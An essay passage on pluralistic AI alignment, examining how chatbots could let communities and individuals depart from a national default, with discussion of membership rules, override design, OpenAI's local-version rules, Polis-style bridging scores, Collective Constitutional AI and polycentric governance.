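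Knowledge is the easiest thing to provide to a woman who wants to leave her community. The assistant can tell her that the community's leaders chose its answers, that other sources answer differently, and where to find them. It can't give her savings, a job or somewhere to live. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas accepts that a right to leave depends on the group, the society outside it and the person's role within it. A boy who has learned carpentry may find it easier to leave than his sister, who has learned only to run a household. Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that girls in many patriarchal groups have less realistic chances of leaving than boys, partly because they get less useful schooling and marry earlier. Their difficulty in leaving also weakens them if they stay, because leaders have less reason to listen to people who can't leave.

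The girl's parents could object that they have a right to raise her in their faith, and that an assistant that kept reminding her she could leave would be campaigning against them. That objection is fair against unprompted reminders, but not against honest answers to her own questions. *Yoder* let parents end formal schooling early, which isn't the same as letting a school's software deny that other answers exist. She may also be too young to move out legally, so for now the assistant mainly needs to keep open her choice to leave later. If it reported her questions to her parents or the school, it would fail badly at this, and she would probably stop asking.

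### Deciding who belongs

The assistant gives her the community's answers because she uses a school account. A public system would need another way to work out who should get those answers. It could ask users whether they belong, consult a government register, accept the community's own list of members, or guess from how people speak and where they live.

The Framework Convention lets members of national minorities choose whether to be treated as such, and adds that "no disadvantage shall result from this choice". People have a stronger right to opt out than to opt in, because the treaty's official explanatory report says that a claim to membership has to be connected to objective facts about the person's identity.

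Self-declaration fits this rule best. People can change their minds, and a system could let them declare membership separately for each subject, so a user could get her church's answers about festivals and a doctor's about medicine. False claims do little harm when they affect only the user's own answers, since an outsider who picks the church's version takes nothing from its members. They matter more if membership brings a vote on the community's default or access to recordings that an Indigenous people keeps private. A declaration can also endanger the user if the system stores it and someone who would harm her obtains it.

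Official registers make false claims of membership harder, but they can also help killers find a group's members. Dutch population registers recorded religion, which helped the German occupiers find the country's Jews, about three quarters of whom died in the Holocaust. In Rwanda in 1994, killers at roadblocks used the ethnic labels on identity cards to pick out Tutsi. Both records existed years before the killings, so a government's good intentions today are not enough to make a register safe.

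Using a community's own rolls respects its authority, but can exclude people with a good claim to belong, as Martinez's children found. In 2007 Cherokee voters restricted citizenship, excluding about 2,800 descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. The vote relied on lists that federal officials drew up around 1900, with a separate roll for people freed from slavery, so even a community's own list may contain a state's old categories. A federal court restored the descendants' rights in 2017. For an AI system, a roll could determine who may help write the community's default, but not who may use it.

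Inferring membership requires nothing from the user, but it produces many mistakes when a community is small. If 200 of 10,000 users belong to a community, a program that recognizes 90 percent of members by their dialect and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else will flag 180 members and 490 other people. Only 27 percent of those who get the community's answers would belong to it. Inferring membership from location also causes errors, because it includes neighbors and misses members who have moved away.

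A model can stereotype people even when it correctly guesses which group they belong to. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, models often missed a subgroup's most common answer even when given the group to represent. Dialect can also trigger prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English.

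Inferring which group a user belongs to also creates a record of something she may have chosen not to reveal. A system could label a woman as Uyghur from her spelling even if she never mentions her ethnicity, and the police could demand that label from the company. She can't correct or delete a label she doesn't know about. People who leave a community may also be treated as if they still belonged to it. If the teenager moves to the city at 18, she will probably keep her accent, and a system that judges by accent could keep giving her answers meant for the community she left.

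## Designs that let regions, communities and individuals depart from the national default

A teenager who moves to the city could turn off answers tailored to her old community if the system had a setting for it, and if her choice overrode what the system guessed from her accent. Developers and researchers have proposed several such overrides, which differ in who decides, what the decision can change, how users learn about it and how it can go wrong.

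### An order of precedence

A system that takes instructions from a constitution, a ministry, a church and a pupil needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The table gives one possible order of priority, with the imagined ministry's school tutor as the example.

| Level | Who sets it | Example for the school tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Rights floor | The constitution and human rights treaties | The tutor never reports a pupil's religious doubts |
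| Binding law | National and regional legislatures | It teaches the required curriculum |
| National default | The ministry | It schedules practice tests on Saturdays |
| Community setting | Representatives the community chooses | It moves the tests to Sundays |
| Personal setting | The pupil | She moves hers to Wednesday evening |

Within the limits set by the rights floor and binding law, the more specific choice takes precedence, so the pupil's setting replaces the community's, and the community's replaces the ministry's. A region's legislature can make binding law where national law hasn't preempted it, and its school authority can choose a setting for its schools.

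Some communities will resent that their members' choices override the community's, but a community setting that members can change still protects the community from the national default.

This order suits answers that mainly affect the person who chose them. The official who personalizes a permit assistant and the brother who claims the whole family plot would both change the outcome for somebody else, so a common rule should bind them. The order also depends on somebody enforcing the rights floor. If a statute forbids a conversation that the floor protects, a company with local staff will probably obey the statute unless a court strikes it down.

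### When an override exists only on paper

Contract lawyers have studied a similar problem, because many rules of contract law are defaults that apply only if the parties don't agree on something else. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, observes that scholars had worked out which rules should be defaults and what the defaults should be, but had no satisfying theory of how people should be able to replace them. Ayres calls the conditions for doing so "altering rules".

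American commercial law presumes that a merchant promises goods fit for ordinary use. To exclude that promise, a seller has to mention "merchantability" or use another recognized formula, such as selling the goods "with all faults". A seller who doesn't know the formula may stay bound by the default. A chatbot could unintentionally have a similar rule. If users can change the national default only through a switch on a settings page, someone who types "please remember that I'm Catholic" may still get the default.

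Altering rules can also differ between people. Ayres describes a Thai restaurant where customers who aren't Asian seem to need more and different words to get truly spicy food. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, models imitated Chinese identities better than Malay ones, so a Malay user might have to explain more than a Chinese user to get an answer that fits.

Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make a default hard to leave. Ayres calls such defaults "sticky" or "quasi-mandatory", because people may legally change them but the effort deters many. A government could announce that everyone is free to change the national default, then require an identity check, a form in the official language and a renewal every term. If 6,000 pupils want their community's version of the tutor and half of those remaining give up at each of four steps, 375 will get it.

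There is little public data on how often people change a chatbot's settings, but the available figures on software suggest that few do. The designer Jared Spool once asked many people for their Microsoft Word settings files and found that fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could choose a reasoning mode for users, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Neither figure concerns values, and people may care more about settings that affect their religion. Still, a developer who expects most dissenters to find a setting by themselves should have some evidence that they will.

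Defaults can also be too easy to leave. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that when it is hard to find out what a default does, people may abandon it without understanding what they are giving up, which makes the default "slippery". Companies can exploit this. American banks, for example, may charge overdraft fees on everyday debit card purchases only if the customer has agreed to the overdraft service. The legal scholar Lauren Willis found that banks could undermine this default, and that the customers who gave it up may have been those it would have helped most (summarized in The Living Library's *When Nudges Fail*).

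A religious school could do the same by having every pupil click "accept" on the community's version on the first day of term. Entering and leaving a community setting therefore need different rules. Before a pupil enters, the system could show her two or three answers that would change, including one she might regret losing, such as information about contraception. She should be able to leave in one step, in any language the system supports, without anyone else being notified.

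### OpenAI's rules for local versions

A company that serves many countries can limit what any of them may change. Rules that OpenAI published in February 2026 let local versions of ChatGPT change an answer's tone but not its balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds.

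The sister would therefore find out if a law had blocked part of an answer about her brother's wedding. A government also couldn't have ChatGPT tell her that nobody in the country supports such weddings, when four in ten people do.

The rules protect her less on the question of whether her brother should be able to marry, because the facts don't settle it. Tone conveys much of the answer to a question like this. One version could open with congratulations and another with a grave remark about family tradition, even if both then listed the same facts in the same proportions.

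The rules are also limited to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, encourages outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. Some prohibitions, including those on persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation, apply everywhere. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would have to follow those prohibitions, but it wouldn't have to tell users what it had left out.

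The *Model Spec* ranks fixed rules that nobody can override first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines on matters such as style. Unlike the five levels above, this order has no level for communities, so a church could set its members' defaults only by becoming a developer. It also differs by putting the developer above the user, so a pupil could override the ministry's choices only where the ministry allowed it.

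OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market", and it says users can always turn to its own consumer products. But neither competition nor those products help a pupil whose school blocks every other chatbot, or somebody who has to use a ministry's assistant to claim a benefit.

Objectivity ranks in the middle of this order. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. This keeps hints in the conversation from shifting a model toward the user's opinions, and the devout sister can still ask outright for a purely religious view. But developers can also give explicit instructions, which users usually can't see. OpenAI promises never to use such hidden instructions to compromise objectivity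 in its own products, but that promise doesn't cover the ministry's products.

The law can stop OpenAI from keeping some of these promises. OpenAI says local versions should never override anything in the *Model Spec* above the level of guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a country banned both the missing content and the notice that it was missing, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise to users or leave the market. Users couldn't easily hold OpenAI to that promise, because the company can change its rules at any time.

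### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers have looked for ways to build disagreement into the model itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

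In the imagined country, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain to the sister why some people would welcome the marriage and others wouldn't. A steerable chatbot would answer from the perspective of her faith if she asked it to. A distributional chatbot would support the marriage in about 40 percent of conversations. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but it would be an odd way to advise her.

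Overton pluralism requires no settings, so it helps people who don't know that another view exists. Ordinary training may already push models in this direction, since long answers tend to mention several perspectives, according to work that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. If the developer uses national opinion as its guide, the range of answers may exclude the views of the smallest communities, and a government that treats Tibetan autonomy as separatism would exclude support for it too.

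Personalization and cultural adaptation are both forms of steerable pluralism, so community and personal settings depend on it. Keeping a model faithful to the chosen perspective is hard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how well models follow the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models that differed widely in how far they applied the intended policy still reached similarly accurate decisions. A community's version of a tutor could likewise pass a test without fully applying the community's perspective. It might give the church's position on Saturdays and weddings but fall back on the national default when a pupil asks about organ donation. Members of the church would have to test it with questions that its builders hadn't seen.

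### Models for communities

A community could also have its own model. In a 2024 design called Modular Pluralism, Feng and colleagues connected a large general model to several small ones, each trained on a particular community's texts. When the system needs to present a range of views, every community model comments on the question and the general model combines the comments. When it needs to present one view, it relies on the community model that best fits that view. A missing community can train a small model and add it without retraining the others.

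The model that combines the comments could lose a minority's view by merging four distinct comments into one bland paragraph. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) avoids the combining step by training one small model to produce several perspectives itself. This is simpler to run, but it leaves a community without a separate part that it can correct or withdraw.

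Separate models may not work better than instructions to a general model. *VITAL* (2025), a test of pluralism on health questions, found that prompting a general model consistently covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism did. General models are trained on a lot of text about the common positions on health, so this result may not extend to communities that have written little. For a large and well-documented religion, though, a page of instructions written and tested by its members is probably a better start than a new model.

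A community that wants deeper changes can adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, did this at the information company Thomson Reuters, starting from a large model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Their work included retraining the model on their own written constitution. On their test of political neutrality, the original model scored 51.5 percent and the version with new values scored 85.3 percent. Its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8 percent, so changing a model's values can weaken its other safeguards. The final Thomson model, which had much more training, scored 97.3 percent on neutrality and 93.4 percent on safety.

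The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and engineering that the company can reuse. A community of 20 million people could pay for such a project at $2 per person. A community of 6,000 would need $75 per person for the final run alone and nearly $6,700 per person for the whole project. Small communities will therefore have to share models or use cheaper methods, unless the state pays.

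### Agreement across groups

Instead of giving each group its own version, a country could look for a default that all its groups accept. Polis, an online platform that helped shape Taiwan's rules on ridesharing, was built for this kind of search. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software sorts them into opinion groups according to their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how the platform then scores each statement. It estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with the statement, and multiplies these probabilities together:

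score(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2) × …

Suppose a majority group has 900 members and a minority group has 100. The table compares this score with a simple headcount.

| Statement | Majority agreeing | Minority agreeing | Headcount | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.095 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

Statement A easily beats statement B on a headcount, but B's score is about five times as high. The permanent minority that loses every ordinary vote can block a statement here, which is what the designers intended. (In practice Polis adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number of votes, so statement C would score about 0.01 instead of 0.)

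The same rule gives every group a veto, whatever its reasons. If the 100 people in the minority believe that women shouldn't run businesses, they can block the principle that a permit assistant must treat women and men alike. A country using this method would therefore need to set its rights floor before voting began. A veto also favors people who like the model's current behavior, because that behavior stays in place when a principle fails.

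In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this score to train a model. They asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant ones. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements in order until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles, and turned them into a written constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's.

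About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the two models did equally well in language and mathematics. But its answers matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because more of its answers gave no opinion. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

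*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, which isn't quite fair to the scoring method. The software found only two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and a statement needed about 85 percent agreement in each if they agreed equally. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. A community of 2 percent would have had about 20 members among the participants. Suppose all 20 were in the larger group, which had 708 people, and opposed a statement that everyone else supported. Agreement in their group would be 97 percent, and the statement would pass easily with a score of 0.97. If the software had recognized them as a third group, the score would have been close to 0.

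Another difficulty is that the score depends on the number of groups. A statement that 80 percent of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five. The organizers therefore have to choose a cut-off that suits the number of groups, and in doing so they decide how much disagreement a principle can face and still pass.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticizes any method that divides people into groups only once. It also shows that multiplying the groups' approval rates can give odd results. Suppose one group has 70 percent of the participants, the other has 30 percent, and 60 percent of all participants approve a statement. If 60 percent of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If the whole minority approves but only 43 percent of the majority does, the score rises to 0.43. Another platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in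 any group, so it would rank the statement with equal support higher.

Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the participants. To score a statement about weddings, for example, they would divide people by their votes on a statement about schools and check whether both sides approved the wedding statement. They would repeat this for every other statement and average the results. In their tests on data from a French presidential election and from Polis, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. It would detect more kinds of disagreement, but it would probably not give a small community a veto, because if only three of 100 statements set the community apart, those three would make up 3 percent of the average.

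All these methods are better at finding agreement than at handling disagreement. In the imagined country, people might agree that a chatbot should state marriage law accurately and shouldn't insult anybody. They wouldn't agree on how it should answer the sister. No principle on that subject would pass, so the model's developer would in effect choose the answer.

### A constitution that keeps its dissents

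The Danish constitution that Beltoft and colleagues propose would record such disagreements by keeping minority versions of contested provisions alongside the main ones. Later revisions could then draw on the losing positions, much as a judge's dissent can persuade a later court. Outsiders could also see if the same community loses every time.

The constitution wouldn't determine how a model uses these versions. The model could present all of them, as in Overton pluralism, follow the main version and offer the others as settings, or leave the matter to a human official. For the school tutor, offering the other versions as settings would allow a recorded dissent to override the main version.

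Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. The model's developers held 25 of the committee's seats, and citizens drawn by lot held the rest. In each of 100 rounds, citizens proposed new provisions and claimed that existing ones were contested, and the committee voted on both. Some citizens were "bad actors" who either proposed harmful provisions or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

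A run counted as a success if no more than 10 percent of the adopted provisions were harmful. At least 95 percent of runs succeeded as long as bad actors made up no more than 55 percent of citizens if they proposed harmful provisions, 80 percent if they flooded the committee, or 65 percent if they mixed the two tactics. This resilience depends heavily on the developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors using both tactics, a committee with 75 percent developers, which gave citizens the least power, still kept out nearly everything harmful, while one with 25 percent developers kept out almost nothing.

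Even with no bad actors, the committee recognized only 82 percent of genuine disagreements, because it lacked time. It could handle 20 items per round, and new proposals took up all 20, so every claim of disagreement lengthened the queue. The members' judgment was not the problem, since each honest member was right 90 percent of the time and a majority of 50 such people is almost never wrong. Flooding made the backlog worse, and the committee then recognized fewer than half of the genuine disagreements on average. A real committee could meet more often, but a small community would still have to compete for its attention.

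The simulation also doesn't model communities. It assumes every honest member is equally good at recognizing a disagreement, whoever is disagreeing. In reality, people who have never lived in a family house may not see why anyone would object to dividing one. If each member recognized a particular community's dissent only 40 percent of the time, the chance that at least half of the committee would recognize it would fall from near certainty to about 10 percent. A larger committee is better at correcting its members' random mistakes, but it is even less likely to recognize a disagreement that most members tend to miss.

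The community may have no one in the room to explain its position. If it makes up 2 percent of the population, the chance that none of the 25 citizens drawn by lot belongs to it is about 60 percent (0.98^25). For a community of 0.5 percent, the chance is about 88 percent. Any member who does get a seat has one vote of 50, and granting contested status takes 25, so a minority needs votes from the majority to have its disagreement recorded.

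Beltoft and colleagues could reduce this problem by lowering the threshold, for instance to a third of the committee, though false claims would also succeed more often. Reserved seats would guarantee some communities a voice but require a decision about which ones count, as in Bosnia. Appeals could also go to a court or an ombudsman, who would judge the evidence of disagreement without asking whether the majority shares that disagreement. In the simulation, a fifth of settled provisions also became permanent. Nobody could contest them again, which would disadvantage a community that had missed the original vote.

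### Many centers of authority

These designs fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them.

| Design | Who decides | What can change | How users find out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules for local versions | The company, within local law | Tone, and whatever the law requires | A notice in the answer | A government's own chatbot falls outside the rules |
| Several views in one answer | Whoever defines "reasonable" | Which views appear | They read them | Unfamiliar views don't appear |
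| Community models or instructions | The community | Its members' answers | A label on the answer, if there is one | High cost, or shallow imitation |
| Cross-group voting | Participants, and organizers who set the cut-off | Shared principles | The published constitution | One group blocks a principle, or a small group goes unnoticed |
| Recorded dissents | A committee | Single provisions | The published minority versions | The majority doesn't recognize the dispute |

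Supporters of polycentric governance want several bodies to hold authority, each over its own domain. The idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers, fishers and villagers managed shared water, fish and forests without a private owner or a central regulator. The arrangements that lasted tended to share eight features. For example, people affected by the rules could help change them, and disputes went to a quick, cheap local forum. In larger systems, small bodies were nested inside bigger ones.

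*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's features to data, models and computing power. For the school tutor, a national body could maintain the shared model and the rights floor, a province could set the curriculum, and the minority's teachers could control their own version. If the tutor misstated the church's teaching, the teachers could get it corrected at a local office within days, instead of waiting years for the Human Rights Committee.

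Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, which could easily become paternalism if one institution decided what flourishing meant. They propose many legitimate centers of oversight and versions of AI that communities can adapt. They also distinguish guidance a user has agreed to from goals someone else imposes. A student consents to guidance by asking the tutor to withhold finished essays, but not when a ministry makes that choice, as in Estonia, even if the choice was wise. The distinction also applies within communities, whose leaders can impose goals as easily as a ministry can.

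Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give a more basic reason for dividing authority. They argue that societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts rather than through shared goals. Because members disagree deeply, an attempt to align everybody may end with one group imposing its values on the rest. Appropriate behavior also depends on the setting, and the same person may want a comedy-writing assistant to behave differently from a teaching assistant. If they are right, a country should spend less effort on getting the national default right and more on procedures for challenging it.

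Several centers can also give conflicting instructions to the same person. A user who is Zulu, Methodist and a trade unionist belongs to three communities, each of which might have its own setting for questions about strikes on a Sunday. She can choose among them if the answer is only for her. If the question concerns a house she shares with relatives, the communities need a common forum, and somebody with authority over all of them has to create it and enforce its decisions. In most countries only the state can do that, so even a polycentric system needs a state that minorities can trust.

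The centers may also be less independent than they look. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* lists among the main threats to shared control a shortage of computing power, members who use a common resource without contributing to it, and companies that call a model open while keeping control of it. A province, a church and an Indigenous people could each write their own settings but all rely on one company's model. When the company replaced that model, all three would have to test their settings again, and a community with two volunteer engineers might not finish before the old version shut down.
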